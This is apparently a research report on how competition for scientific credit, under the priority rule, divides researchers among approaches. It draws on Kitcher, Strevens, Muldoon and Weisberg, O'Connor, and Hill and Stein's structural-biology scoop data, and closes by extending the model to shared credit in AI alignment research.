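When credit is divided by marginal contribution, the priority rule moves one person toward the best split, but two more would have to move to reach it. The rule falls short because a group that succeeds alongside its rival still gets the credit half the time, even though the community would have had the answer without that group.

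With credit divided equally, as in Kitcher's lottery, the rule moves people in the wrong direction. Equal shares already draw too many people to crystallography, and the priority rule draws five more. So Strevens's argument favours the priority rule only if scientists' rewards reflect what each of them added. If everyone on the winning approach has the same chance of the credit, paying the runners-up as well would give a slightly better division. (Strevens returned to the problem of crowding in his 2013 paper on herding.)

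These differences are tiny compared with the loss from not dividing researchers at all. Herding gives a 0.497 chance of success, while every scheme in the table gives more than 0.60. In this example, the choice of scheme matters far less than whether researchers lose something by joining a crowd.

Muldoon and Weisberg also note that Strevens assumes each additional scientist contributes less than the one before. His argument therefore does not cover approaches that need a critical mass of researchers, where the priority rule could leave a whole field on one approach, just as Kitcher's lottery does.

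### Is a second discovery worthless?

In Kitcher's molecule example, a second discovery is worthless because he assumes that chemists can recognise the right structure when they see it. In many fields, researchers can't recognise a correct result that way, so somebody else has to obtain the same result before anyone should rely on it.

Romero argues that unreliable findings undermine the case for the priority rule. A winner contributes everything only if the finding is sound, but journals award priority after peer review, and reviewers don't repeat the experiments. A large project to repeat published psychology experiments reproduced only about 39% of the findings. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to confirm 53 landmark papers in preclinical cancer research and succeeded with 11%. Other researchers had cited the papers that failed about as often as those that held up. Researchers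 whose papers failed had still received credit for being first, without making the contribution that was supposed to justify it.

The objection is strong for experimental fields, but it mostly doesn't affect the lottery, because a prize for an unsound result still discourages people from joining a crowd. It does change the division that society should want. If a second success is worth as much as the first, the best split in the example goes back from 58–42 to 55–45, and the community also needs people to check announced results, which the priority rule gives them almost no reason to do.

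### Unequal tickets

Another assumption of the lottery is that everyone working on a successful method has the same chance of the prize. Rubin and Schneider give a reason to doubt this with a simulation in which two scientists independently make the same discovery. News of it spreads through a network of 100 researchers, each of whom credits the discoverer whose claim reaches them through their closest contact. A discoverer wins the prestige if at least two thirds of the community credit her.

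In the simulation, scientists with more connections won more often. When one social group had entered the field earlier than another, the earlier group's members won about 42% of the contests between the groups, lost about 17%, and tied the rest. Both groups had the same ability, and the earlier group did better because its members had had more time to make connections.

This is unfair, but it doesn't necessarily make researchers crowd into the same methods. If a poorly connected chemist has half the usual chance of credit whichever method she uses, she makes the same choice as before. If the well-connected chemists have all gathered in crystallography, she has an extra reason to leave. Diversity would suffer if people overlooked work on unpopular methods because few of their contacts used them. Members of a small group would then be less likely to get credit for a success, which would remove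 the main attraction of joining one. Rubin and Schneider do conclude that the priority rule can push the division of labor away from the best one.

### Why science has a priority rule

Kitcher and Strevens show that competition for credit can divide a community among different approaches without a planner when researchers know how many people are using each approach and how likely each is to succeed. They don't show that the priority rule exists because it has this effect, and there are other explanations of its origin.

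Romero reports an explanation for the priority rule from the economist Paula Stephan. Once a scientist publishes a finding, everyone can use it for free and she can no longer sell it, so a market gives her little reason to produce it. Credit for being first gives her a kind of ownership that survives publication. On this account, the rule exists to get discoveries made and shared, and any effect on how researchers divide themselves is a by-product.

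According to Rubin and Schneider, Strevens regards the priority rule as a special case of a "grand reward scheme", in which society rewards people in proportion to the benefit they actually bring. This would explain why the rule seems fair to scientists who have never thought about the division of labor.

If the priority rule arose to encourage publication, or because people find it fair, nobody adjusted it to divide researchers well among approaches. Everyone in a field could then accept its customs for giving credit even if those customs do little to draw anyone away from the most popular approach.

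## Checking for conditions in which competition for credit causes crowding

Kitcher's prize seekers left crystallography because they could see how crowded it was and had a reasonably accurate view of model-building's prospects. Without that knowledge, competing for the same prize can lead them to stay. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens asks how the priority rule might fail. He writes that, if all goes well, the rule deprives fashionable but oversubscribed ideas of further resources. Several conditions can prevent this, and each leaves signs that an outsider can look for.

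### Researchers who cannot see the whole field

A scientist seeking a prize can't tell whether she would gain by leaving her current approach unless she knows how many competitors she has. Muldoon and Weisberg doubt that most scientists know this. They accept that scientists could know it in the search for the structure of DNA, the case Kitcher's molecule example is based on, because the field was small. In a larger field, a scientist mostly hears about work by her own laboratory, people nearby and people she already knows.

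To find out how much this matters, Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects. The projects had the same payoff and ceiling, but one was harder and needed more people to get close to its ceiling. The scientists were scattered at random over a 35 by 35 grid whose opposite edges join up. Distance on the grid represented difficulty of communication, so each scientist could see only the colleagues within a certain radius. The scientists took turns in random order. On her turn, each worked out what she would add to either project, given the colleagues she could see, and chose the one that offered her the greater reward. Each scientist took ten turns so that the division of labor could settle.

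When everyone could see everyone, most of the scientists worked on the harder project, as they should in a community of that size. As the radius within which they could see others shrank, more of them chose the easier one. At a radius of 12 or less, most chose the easier project, and below 7 nobody worked on the harder one. A circle of radius 12 covers about 37% of the grid, so a scientist could still see roughly 185 people at that radius. At a radius of 7 she could see about 63. These thresholds are considerably lower in a denser population.

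The scientists make this mistake because each treats the colleagues she can see as the whole field. A small community does best when everyone works on the easier project, and a scientist who sees 63 people acts as if she were in a small community.

Muldoon and Weisberg rewarded their simulated scientists for their marginal contributions, the scheme Strevens calls Marge. They did not simulate the priority rule but argued that it would make the crowding worse. The rule draws extra people to the project with the better chance of success, which too many have already joined out of ignorance, so the other project might end up with nobody.

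The molecule example supports them, at least if everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of the prize. Suppose the same 100 chemists, with ceilings of 0.5 and 0.3 and k = 0.05, each see a fair sample of the field, themselves included, and believe that the sample is the whole field. The table gives the resulting numbers of crystallographers and model-builders, and the community's chance of success.

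| People each chemist can see | Credit for marginal contribution | Equal chance of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 55–45, chance 0.736 | 66–34, chance 0.727 |
| 50 | 60–40, chance 0.735 | 76–24, chance 0.698 |
| 20 | 75–25, chance 0.702 | 100–0, chance 0.497 |

A chemist who sees 20 crystallographers and no model-builders stays in crystallography, as she would if there were only 20. But there are 80 more she can't see, so her real chance of the prize is less than a third of what she thinks. She would leave if she could see only four more of them.

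Muldoon and Weisberg expect scientists to fail if they try to estimate how a whole field divides its work by extrapolating from the work they see. Scientists talk mostly to colleagues who do similar work, so their samples are biased. They also don't know how large the field is, and membership lists and conference attendance are poor guides to its size.

Knowing the field's size matters less when the field is large, though. With 1,000 chemists who each see a representative fifth of the field, competition still puts about 63% of them on crystallography, almost the same share as if they could all see each other. This is because 200 people are enough to bring both methods near their ceilings, and beyond that only the proportions matter. A biased sample can also push people away from a crowd. A crystallographer who sees 50 people, all of them crystallographers, will think that nobody is building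 models and will switch to building them, even if 34 people already do.

The harmful mistake is to underestimate how many people are working on the popular approach. To check for it, one can ask researchers how many people work on each approach and compare their answers with a count. If teams often learn of a competitor only when the competitor's paper appears, that is a cruder sign, because they can't have considered that competitor when they chose the problem.

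### Researchers who disagree about how hard a project is

In a second set of simulations, Muldoon and Weisberg let every scientist see all the others but gave them different beliefs about how easy each project was. The true easiness values were 0.02 for the harder project and 0.03 for the easier one. Each scientist drew her estimates from normal distributions centred on these values, so the community's estimates were right on average.

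The errors did not cancel out. With 500 scientists, 1% ended up on the wrong project when the standard deviation of their estimates was 0.005, the smallest tested, 2.5% when it was 0.01, and 7% when it was 0.02. When Muldoon and Weisberg made the easier project easier still, at 0.06, these figures rose to just over 2%, just over 4% and nearly 12%. In all these runs, too many scientists chose the easier project. With only 50 scientists, too many chose the harder project, and about 17% were wrongly on it even at the smallest standard deviation.

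These percentages measure misplaced people rather than lost discoveries. In the large community, 7% of 500 is 35 people. By Muldoon and Weisberg's formula, moving 35 people from the harder project to the easier one lowers the sum of the two chances of success by less than 0.1% if both projects have the same ceiling, because each project still has more people than it needs. The largest variance is also extreme, since its standard deviation of 0.02 is as large as the harder project's true easiness. Unless the program prevents it, about one scientist in six would draw a negative estimate and believe that adding people makes success less likely.

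Disagreement about difficulty therefore looks like a weak cause of crowding in a large field where everyone can see what the others are doing. But Muldoon and Weisberg also combined this disagreement, at a standard deviation of 0.01, with a limited radius of vision. As the radius fell from 24 to 9, too many scientists chose the easier project, and the error was larger than with either disagreement or limited vision alone. From 9 to 5, the division improved again. Scientists who see few colleagues are drawn to the easier project, but some mistake the harder project for the easier one and keep it going.

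A field can thus have a reasonable division of labor because two mistakes offset each other, and correcting only one of them may do harm. If these scientists learned how hard the projects really are but could still see only their nearest colleagues, those who had kept the harder project going by mistake would have no reason to stay on it.

### Researchers who copy what they see

Seeing what colleagues are doing prevents crowding only if researchers use the information to avoid each other. Weisberg describes simulations he first ran with Muldoon, in which a community of scientists explores a landscape. Each point is an approach, and its height is the scientific significance of what that approach would reveal. The landscape has two hills, and the scientists start on low ground without knowing where the hills are.

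"Followers" look at the eight neighbouring approaches and move to the best one already tried, if it is better than their own. "Mavericks" look at the same neighbours but prefer approaches that nobody has tried. Weisberg measured progress as the share of worthwhile approaches that the community had visited. A hundred mavericks reached 0.55 after 200 rounds, and 400 reached 0.90. Four hundred followers reached only 0.17, even after 1,000 rounds, because most of them clustered together and got stuck on approaches of little value. Followers even did worse than scientists who ignored everyone else. This surprised Weisberg and Muldoon, who had expected imitating the best work to help.

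Followers made more progress when they could see further. Progress was about 0.10 for a group of 150 when each could see only adjacent approaches, and it rose steadily as Weisberg widened their view to a radius of 20. This agrees with the result for 500 scientists choosing between two projects, where a short view also caused crowding.

The gap between 0.17 and 0.90 probably exaggerates the harm that copying does. Weisberg's measure doesn't count repeat visits to an approach, so it favours scientists who spread out. His mavericks also lose nothing by going their own way. He admits that a real maverick would have to keep starting from scratch and would rarely get a grant. He thinks scientists behave more like followers than mavericks, partly for those reasons.

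The priority rule should make researchers more like mavericks, because an approach that somebody has already explored offers less chance of being first. We can check whether this happens in a particular field by looking at the papers that follow a successful one. The field is rewarding followers if most of these papers make small changes to the same method and their authors still get good positions and plenty of citations.

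### Credit that ignores what each researcher adds

Researchers who know everything about their field can still crowd into one project if its credit is large enough to be worth sharing. This can happen in a game proposed by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Sigal Oren and studied by Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018). Researchers choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty, and more important projects carry more credit. Each person on a project has the same independent chance of succeeding, and those who succeed divide the credit equally. The community benefits only once from each completed project, however many people complete it.

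Suppose two researchers can each choose between two projects, and either project is sure to succeed if anyone tries it. One project is worth 1 and the other 0.49. If both researchers take the first, each gets 0.5 in credit, and neither wants to switch because the other project would bring her only 0.49. The community gets 1 instead of 1.49, because the second researcher on the more valuable project adds nothing but still gets half the credit.

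Kleinberg and Oren proved that with n researchers, the best division of labor is worth at most 2 − 1/n times as much as the division that equal sharing of credit produces. For two researchers the limit is 1.5, so the example is close to the worst case. For ten researchers the limit is 1.9, and a field comes close to it if it has one project worth 1 and nine others worth 0.099 each. All ten researchers choose the large project because a tenth of its credit, 0.1, is more than 0.099, and the community gets 1 instead of 1.891. The field most at risk is therefore one with a single famous problem and many small useful jobs.

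So equal sharing always secures at least half of what the community could have had, but only if the first person on a project adds the most. Where approaches need a critical mass, the loss can be greater. In the earlier example with an S-shaped return function, chemists who all started on model-building stayed there with a 0.3 chance of success, although a planner could have achieved a 0.8 chance, about 2.7 times as high.

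One way to fix the two-researcher case is to give the lesser project more credit than it is worth. If the community gives 0.51 in credit for work worth 0.49, one of the researchers will move to that project. The amount doesn't have to be exact, since any credit between 0.5 and 2 leads to one researcher on each project. A field that gives a useful but minor result more credit than it deserves may be improving its division of labor.

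The other repair is to favour one researcher over the other. If both work on the important project and the better known gets 52% of the credit, her colleague would get 0.48, so he would leave for the project worth 0.49. Kleinberg and Oren proved that if all the researchers are equally able, some scheme of favouritism always leads to the best division. Their scheme ranks the researchers and gives almost all the credit for a project to the highest-ranked person who succeeds at it. A researcher earns substantial credit only when everyone ranked above them on the project fails, so their expected credit is close to what they add to the work of those people.

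This is a surprising defence of something people often complain about in science, that famous researchers get too much of the credit. But it works only if the less famous researcher can get full credit on the project he moves to. If the community overlooks him there too, because credit follows social connections, he has no reason to move.

Carmon and colleagues found that a dislike of being scooped can also help. They reduced each researcher's reward by a penalty for the risk of being scooped, and proved that for identical researchers this lowers the worst possible loss from a factor of 2 to less than 1.5. In the two-researcher case, a penalty slightly above 0.01 for sharing the important project would be enough to make one of them leave. The penalty also improved the outcome significantly in randomly generated cases where the researchers learn from repeated play, even when the researchers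 differed.

The test for this problem is whether a researcher would gain or lose credit by moving from the most crowded project to the most useful neglected one. Asking whether important work gets more credit than unimportant work doesn't help, because in the two-researcher case credit matched importance exactly and the problem still arose. The visible sign is that several teams finish the same prominent project while useful jobs that anyone could do remain undone.

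### Researchers who are biased towards one programme

Competition for credit also limits the crowding caused by scientists' bias towards a programme, but does not eliminate it. Strevens calls this a "braking effect".

The molecule example shows roughly how much competition for the prize limits herding. Suppose the chemists believe that crystallography has a ceiling of 0.7, when the true figure is 0.5, and are right about model-building. If they all used the method they thought better, all 100 would use crystallography. When they compete for the prize, they split 77 to 23, compared with 66 to 34 for chemists without the bias. The bias removes some of the benefit of competition, but the community still has a 0.694 chance of success, far above the 0.497 it would have if everyone used crystallography.

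The prize can fail completely to draw chemists away from crystallography if they underestimate model-building. If they put model-building's ceiling at 0.09 when it is really 0.3, all 100 stay on crystallography, just as they would if 0.09 were correct. Only the ratio between the two ceilings affects a prize seeker's choice. Overestimating crystallography can raise this ratio only from 5:3 to 7:3, because in Kitcher's model the two methods cannot both succeed, so their chances cannot add up to more than 1. Underestimating model-building can raise the ratio without limit, because the chemists can put its chance as close to zero as they like.

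Asking researchers what they think of the neglected approaches is therefore more informative than asking about the popular one. If most of them think an alternative has almost no chance, credit will not keep people working on it, and one should find out how they reached that opinion.

Their papers may help to answer this. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Methodology, Systemic Risk, and the Economics Profession*, which introduces the journal issue in which Strevens's and Weisberg's articles appeared, defines "dominant" explanations as those formulated and defended largely without reference to competing alternatives. By that definition, papers on a dominant approach compare its new versions with older ones and rarely with a rival. This does not prove bias, because researchers may have good reasons to think a rival is no longer worth pursuing. If they do, one should be able to find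 the work that supports those reasons.

### Laboratories that pass on safe work

A field can also come to favour one kind of work without anyone being biased. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (O'Connor 2019) compares safe projects, which usually bring modest credit, with risky ones, which usually fail but bring a lot of credit when they succeed. Other philosophers had already suggested that scientists might avoid risky experiments because each would prefer that someone else run them. Kyle Stanford added the influence of funders and peer review, and severe competition for academic jobs.

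O'Connor instead simulated which laboratories survive. The community has 100 laboratories, each equally likely to start as conservative or risk-taking. A conservative project succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit. A successful risky project earns between 2 and 20 units, depending on the simulation, but each risk-taking laboratory has its own success rate, and low rates are more common than high ones. In each round, the oldest laboratory in a random sample closes. The laboratory with the most credit in another sample then produces a new one, as when a successful scientist's student gets a job and starts a group. O'Connor ran each version 1,000 times, for 1,000 rounds each time.

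If students inherited their adviser's success rate, this process helped the risk-takers. Many of them failed, but the few who succeeded did so well that they produced a large share of the new laboratories. Fierce competition for jobs increased this advantage, contrary to what Stanford had suggested. But O'Connor points out that a successful risky project is often hard to repeat, since a student can learn careful routine work from an adviser but may not learn how to have another brilliant idea. When the success rates of risk-takers' students were instead drawn at random, the process favoured conservative laboratories.

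In one of O'Connor's settings, risky laboratories succeed at most 38% of the time. If a risky success earns 5 units, the best risk-taking laboratory averages 1.9 units per project, more than twice the 0.8 of a conservative one. A student who draws a new success rate averages only 0.58, and about one such student in five has no chance of success. The adviser wins the competition to place students, but most of those students then lose to conservative laboratories.

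O'Connor offers the model as an account of how this could happen, without data on real laboratories. A larger prize may not solve the problem, because persuading people to take a risk doesn't make the successful ones any better at training successors. One can look for this problem in a real field by following the students of researchers who succeeded with an unusual approach. If most of the students move to the popular approach within a few years, or leave the field, the unusual approach probably won't outlast the people who started it.

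### Projects that are too alike

Two teams can work on approaches with different names that would succeed or fail together. In 1987 the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin studied the portfolio of projects that competing researchers choose. One question about any such portfolio is whether the projects are too similar.

Suppose two teams compete for a prize worth 1. The first team's approach has a 0.5 chance of success. The second team can use a variant that relies on the same assumption, so that both succeed or both fail, and each is equally likely to finish first. Its expected credit is then 0.25. It could instead try an unrelated approach with a 0.3 chance of success. It would win the whole prize if it alone succeeded, and half on average if both teams did. Its expected credit would then be 0.225, so it chooses the variant.

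The community would have preferred the second team to choose the unrelated approach, which raises the chance that somebody succeeds from 0.5 to 0.65. But the gain in credit would go to the first team, which would more often succeed alone, raising its expected credit from 0.25 to 0.425. In this example, the second team will choose an unrelated approach only if that approach has more than a 1 in 3 chance of success, although the community gains from any chance above zero.

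Competition still gives the second team some reason to try a different approach, though a weaker reason than the community would like. An unrelated approach with a 0.4 chance of success would bring the team 0.3 in expected credit, so it would choose that over the variant, even though the variant is more likely to succeed. The community's loss is smaller if a second success also has value. As Strevens notes, two cures for the same disease may do more good together than either would alone if some patients respond to only one of them.

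Counting the people working on each approach will miss this problem, because the variant counts as a separate approach. One has to check, for each pair of approaches, whether the discovery that would end one would also end the other. If a single discovery would end most of a field's approaches, its researchers are crowded together even if they give their work different names.

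## Measuring what being first is worth: evidence from structural biology

Competition for credit moves researchers away from crowded problems only if the losers of a race get less credit than the winner; in Kitcher's lottery, they get none. Measuring how much they lose in practice requires pairs of teams that did the same work at the same time, so that little except finishing order can explain differences in how they fared afterwards. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found more than 1,600 such races in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules.

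### How the Protein Data Bank reveals races

In most fields, races are hard to identify. Two economists may both study how a minimum wage affects employment but use such different data and methods that neither paper makes the other redundant. A team that loses a race may also drop its project and leave no record that it competed.

Structural biologists have a better-defined target. They usually want the shape of a known protein, and they use X-ray crystallography to find it 91% of the time. Once somebody has published a structure, later papers on it mostly confirm the first. Nearly all journals require authors to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of more than 150,000 structures, before publishing a paper about it. The archive keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, or for a year if none does, so a team that gives up after making the deposit still leaves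 a dated record.

Hill and Stein count a team as scooped if a rival's structure for the same or a very similar protein became public after the team deposited its own structure but before that structure was released. The scooped team had therefore finished its structure without seeing the rival's. In one race, a group at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a group at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine group caught up and deposited its structure a week before the Leiden group, and its structure was released two months earlier. The Irvine group published in *Science*. The Leiden group learned of the rival paper while its own was under review, and published in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. Over the next five years, the Irvine paper received 52 citations and the Leiden paper received 39.

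The 1,611 races took place between 1999 and 2017 and involved about 5% of all projects in the archive. Hill and Stein left out races in which the teams finished less than two weeks apart, because it is unclear who won.

Comparing winners with losers is fair only if winning is largely a matter of luck. It isn't entirely luck, since 28% of winning teams came from the world's top 50 universities, compared with 22% of losing teams. But when Hill and Stein predicted each team's citations from its past record, the winners' predicted advantage averaged only about 6% of the average paper's citations, and adjusting for the teams' records hardly changed the results. This also supports, to some extent, Kitcher's assumption that everyone using a successful method has the same chance of the prize, at least among teams that finish a structure.

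### What the loser loses

The table gives the average result for winning teams and, for scooped teams, that average minus the estimated effect of losing.

| Outcome | Winning team | Scooped team |
|---|---|---|
| Published the project | 88% | 85% |
| Published it in a top-ten journal | 32% | 26% |
| Citations in five years | 28.8 | 22.8 |
| Among the most-cited 10% of papers | 15% | 11% |

Being scooped rarely stops a team from publishing, but it makes the team about a fifth less likely to reach a top journal, and its paper receives 21% fewer citations. The winning paper gets 56% of the pair's combined citations, and the scooped paper gets the other 44%.

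Most of the citation loss comes from where the paper appears. When both papers in a race reached a ranked journal, the scooped paper received 16% fewer citations than the winner, but only 4% fewer than a winning paper in the same journal. Of the few scooped papers that appeared in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, 90% were already under review when the rival structure came out. This suggests that editors and reviewers at top journals turn away most papers that arrive after a scoop.

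The loss also grows with the delay. A structure that comes out within a month of the winner's receives about as many citations, while one eight months later receives about half as many. Part of this difference may be because teams with weaker projects take longer to publish.

Losing a single race has a modest effect on a career. Over the next five years, members of scooped teams published about as many papers as members of winning teams, but received 20% fewer citations to their later work. The gap was 34% for scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less and 16% for more experienced ones. Scooped scientists in the newer group were also 12% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences during that time. Over ten years, the estimated effects were smaller and much less certain.

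Being well known was worth more than being first. When the two teams had similar reputations, the winner received about 55% of their combined citations. A well-known team that beat a lesser-known one received 65%, but a lesser-known team that won received only 46%. Coming first therefore added about 11 percentage points to either team's share, while being the better-known team added about 19. This fits Rubin and Schneider's argument that credit follows attention. The advantage of reputation also gives lesser-known teams another reason to avoid a protein if they know a famous laboratory is working on it.

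### What scientists think they would lose

When researchers choose a project, they can act only on what they believe they would lose if they were scooped. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine that they had just completed a very promising project, and then that a competitor had published the same result in *Science*. The table compares their answers with all projects in the archive and with those most like the imagined case. In those projects, a rival finished soon after the team deposited its structure, and one of the two published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*.

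| | Scientists' estimate | All projects | Most similar projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a scoop before publication | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing after a scoop | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Citations lost through a scoop | 59% | 21% | 14% |

The scientists' own estimates imply an expected loss of about 16% of a project's citations (the chance of a scoop multiplied by the citations lost), but the figure for the most similar projects is only about 1%. The 822 respondents were 9% of those who received the survey, and people who worry about scoops may have been more likely to reply. Respondents may also have been thinking of rival papers that overlap with their own in ways the archive does not record. Still, a difference this large suggests that many structural biologists fear scoops more than they need to.

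Hill and Stein hope their results will calm these fears, but that might have a downside for the division of labor. In the models of Carmon and colleagues, a dislike of being scooped improves the division by making researchers avoid projects that others have chosen. If real researchers avoid crowded projects for the same reason, they may do so partly because they overestimate the risk of being scooped.

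Researchers can avoid crowded projects only if they know what others are working on, however, and structural biologists are secretive. In the same survey, 80% said they rarely or never share findings before journal publication. When the field was small, crystallographers had an honor system that discouraged them from starting a project they knew a colleague was working on. That custom must have spread researchers across projects quite effectively, but it broke down as the field became larger and more competitive.

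### What a shared prize means for the models

Economists who model scientific races usually assume that the winner gets all the credit. In structural biology, the winner gets 56% of the citations and the loser gets 44%. This split alone doesn't establish that competition for credit does much less to spread researchers across different problems than the models predict.

Suppose a structure would bring a team 100 citations if no one else were working on it, and a second team is deciding whether to join the race, with an even chance of winning. If the winner took all the citations, the second team could expect 50, so it would prefer to work alone on any other structure worth more than 50. If the two papers instead split the 100 citations 56 to 44, the second team would still expect 50 and make the same choice. As long as the total is fixed, the split doesn't change how many citations evenly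 matched teams can expect on average.

The result is different if the second paper's citations add to the first paper's total instead of reducing it. Suppose the winner gets its full 100 and the loser gets 79 more. The second team then expects 89.5 citations, and will leave the race only for a structure worth at least 90. Having a rival lowers its expected citations by about 10 instead of 50.

So the same 21% gap between winner and loser could be consistent with an incentive to avoid crowds as strong as the one in Kitcher's lottery, or with one about a fifth as strong. The actual strength is probably somewhere in between, because a second paper is likely to take some citations from the first and attract others of its own. Finding out would require comparing structures in races with equally important ones that only one team was solving. In the archive as a whole, structures in races received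 more citations over five years than others (26 against 17), but they were also more scientifically important.

A shared prize may even help slightly when researchers are on rival approaches, as it did in the molecule example when each group divided its credit equally. But most races in the archive are between teams using the same approach, and a smaller penalty for having rivals gives those teams less reason to leave that approach.

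### Why the most promising structures are often the worst

Fear of losing affects how people work as well as what they work on. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who is choosing how long to spend on a project. More time makes the work better but gives a rival more chance to finish first. The project's value to her is

e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b].

Here m is the time she spends, P is the project's potential and Q(m) is the quality of the finished work, which rises with m. π is her chance of finishing first, and a and b are the shares of credit for first and second place. The first term discounts later rewards at a rate r. If a and b were equal, her chance of winning would not affect her credit, and a rival would give her no reason to hurry. She stops sooner as the gap between a and b grows.

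In the model, scientists also choose how much to invest in starting a project. They invest more in projects with high potential, so those projects have more competitors. The model therefore predicts that scientists will rush most when working on the most important questions.

To test this, Hill and Stein estimated the potential of 20,434 newly solved structures by predicting how often other papers would cite them. The predictions used only what scientists could have known beforehand, such as the protein's organism and how many papers already discussed it. Hill and Stein then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th, excluding those from groups with a different mission. The high-potential structures were over 60% more likely to be in a race (about 10% compared with 6%). After collecting their X-ray data, scientists usually took 1.8 years to finish a low-potential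 structure and about two and a half months less to finish a high-potential one.

The high-potential structures also scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality. The quality score combines the sharpness of the X-ray data, how well the structure fits data the scientists set aside, and how many of its angles are physically implausible. It therefore measures how well the scientists did the work, regardless of how important the work was.

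Allowing for the size and complexity of proteins, which may make the important ones harder to solve, reduces the difference in quality by only about a tenth. The difference also persists among structures from the same laboratory head, so it isn't simply a result of careless scientists choosing the important proteins. In a separate survey experiment across several fields, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition researchers believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks.

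People flock to promising proteins, which shows that they go where the credit is, as Kitcher's model requires. But these proteins are often medically useful too, so people who cared only about being useful might make the same choice.

### Scientists with less reason to race

Hill and Stein also studied scientists with less interest in being first, those in structural-genomics groups. These publicly funded teams aim to cover the whole range of protein shapes, including those that few others study, so that later structures become easier to solve. They published papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists.

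The estimated gap in quality between low- and high-potential structures was about 0.26 standard deviations for structural-genomics groups and about 0.65 for other scientists. The structural-genomics groups also spent nearly two months longer on high-potential structures than on low-potential ones, while other scientists spent less time on them. On low-potential structures, both did work of similar quality. Hill and Stein attribute the difference between the two gaps, about 0.4 standard deviations, to competition. This assumes that difficulty affects both kinds of scientist alike, which is uncertain because the structural-genomics groups mostly solved smaller and simpler proteins.

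The structural-genomics groups also worked in less crowded research areas. Only 3% of their structures were in races, compared with 8% of other structures, and their proteins had each appeared in about two earlier papers on average, compared with nearly seven for the other proteins.

This is encouraging for mission-led work, because it suggests that people who don't depend on being first can take more care over important problems. The groups' spread across neglected proteins is weaker evidence of what people with a mission would choose if left to themselves, because these groups were instructed to cover such proteins. Scientists who want a particular problem solved may instead join whichever approach looks best, as Kitcher's high-minded chemists did.

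### Paying for second place

Later teams eventually recovered most of the quality lost to racing, but improving a structure usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that racing had made worse, or between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion allowing for uncertainty about the cost of an experiment. Meanwhile, about 35% of structures from ordinary laboratories are less sharp than drug designers are said to need.

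Rushing can take other forms in other fields. Hill and Stein point to a 2021 model by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan in which researchers choose their sample size. Larger samples take longer to collect, so competition leads to smaller samples and less reliable results.

One remedy is scoop protection, which gives more credit to a team that finishes second. Since 2018 the journal *PLoS Biology* has had a formal policy of considering papers that confirm or extend a recently published study, including papers from teams that lost a race. In the formula above, this raises b without changing a, so teams gain less by finishing first and have less reason to hurry.

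Scoop protection could also weaken the incentive to avoid crowds. It makes joining a race more attractive if it adds to the two teams' total credit, but not if it only moves credit from the winner to the loser, because the average reward for joining then stays the same. A second paper in a good journal probably adds some credit and moves some. In a field with too much rushing and too little variety, scoop protection could therefore reduce rushing but leave even less variety.

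Another reason to reward second place is that, as Romero points out, the priority rule discourages people from checking the first result. His main example is a 2011 paper by the psychologist Daryl Bem, who reported that people remembered words better if they were going to practise them after the memory test. Bem ran nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and his paper got past four reviewers and two editors at a leading journal. Reviewers can check whether a method looks sound, but that doesn't rule out selective reporting or fraud.

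Races in structural biology provide some of the missing checks by accident. The Leiden group reported that the Irvine structure was essentially identical to its own, so its losing effort served as an independent check. About 85% of scooped teams publish, so many important structures get a second, independent solution. This doesn't help with results that only one team was pursuing. Anyone who repeats one of those will usually finish long after the first team, when little credit remains for coming second.

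### Whether priority spreads researchers over approaches

None of this work directly tests whether the priority rule spreads researchers over rival approaches. Hill and Stein mention that a larger or smaller reward for being first might change which projects scientists choose, but they don't analyse this. Nearly all the scientists in both of their papers used the same method, so the races show the penalty for losing to someone using the same approach, but not whether that penalty leads scientists to choose a different one. The 2021 model and Romero's argument are about the reliability of research.

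The closest evidence comes from teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet deposited a structure when a rival's came out. Those who carried on took about 1.4 years longer than teams scooped after depositing. They were more likely to include several structures in their paper, and their titles used "structure" less often and words such as "function" or "mechanism" more often. Losing a race pushed them toward questions the winner had not answered. But they moved only after losing, whereas Kitcher's chemists leave a crowded method because they expect to lose. They also stayed with the same protein and usually the same method. The sample leaves out any team that gave up before depositing anything.

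A direct test would require a change in how much credit scientists get for finishing second. For example, when journals begin to accept scooped papers, researchers could check whether the scientists who publish in them become more willing to adopt methods that many of their colleagues already use.

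## Judging how credit works in alignment research

When two teams of structural biologists reach the same result, both leave dated records of it, so Hill and Stein could measure what the slower team lost. Nobody appears to have done anything similar for AI alignment. The field has no archive of such records, and its researchers often disagree about whether anyone has solved a given problem. Outsiders learn how the field gives credit mostly from its members' accounts of how they work.

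Credit in alignment research is usually described as diffuse, meaning that everyone who works on a successful approach gets some. Even a little sharing of this kind could remove the incentive to leave a crowded approach.

### How shared credit changes the prize lottery

In Kitcher's lottery, one person on the successful method wins the prize and her colleagues get nothing. Suppose instead that each colleague gets a share s of what the winner gets. If n people use method i, each of them can expect

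p_i(n)(1 + s(n − 1))/n,

where p_i(n) is the method's chance of success. This extension of the lottery is the report's own. When s is zero, it reduces to Kitcher's version.

The table shows the stable split of the same 100 chemists, with k = 0.05 and ceilings of 0.5 for crystallography and 0.3 for model-building.

| Each colleague's share of the winner's credit | Crystallographers and model-builders | Community's chance of success |
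|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66–34 | 0.727 |
| 0.5% | 72–28 | 0.712 |
| 1% | 79–21 | 0.685 |
| 1.5% | 87–13 | 0.637 |
| 2% | 100–0 | 0.497 |

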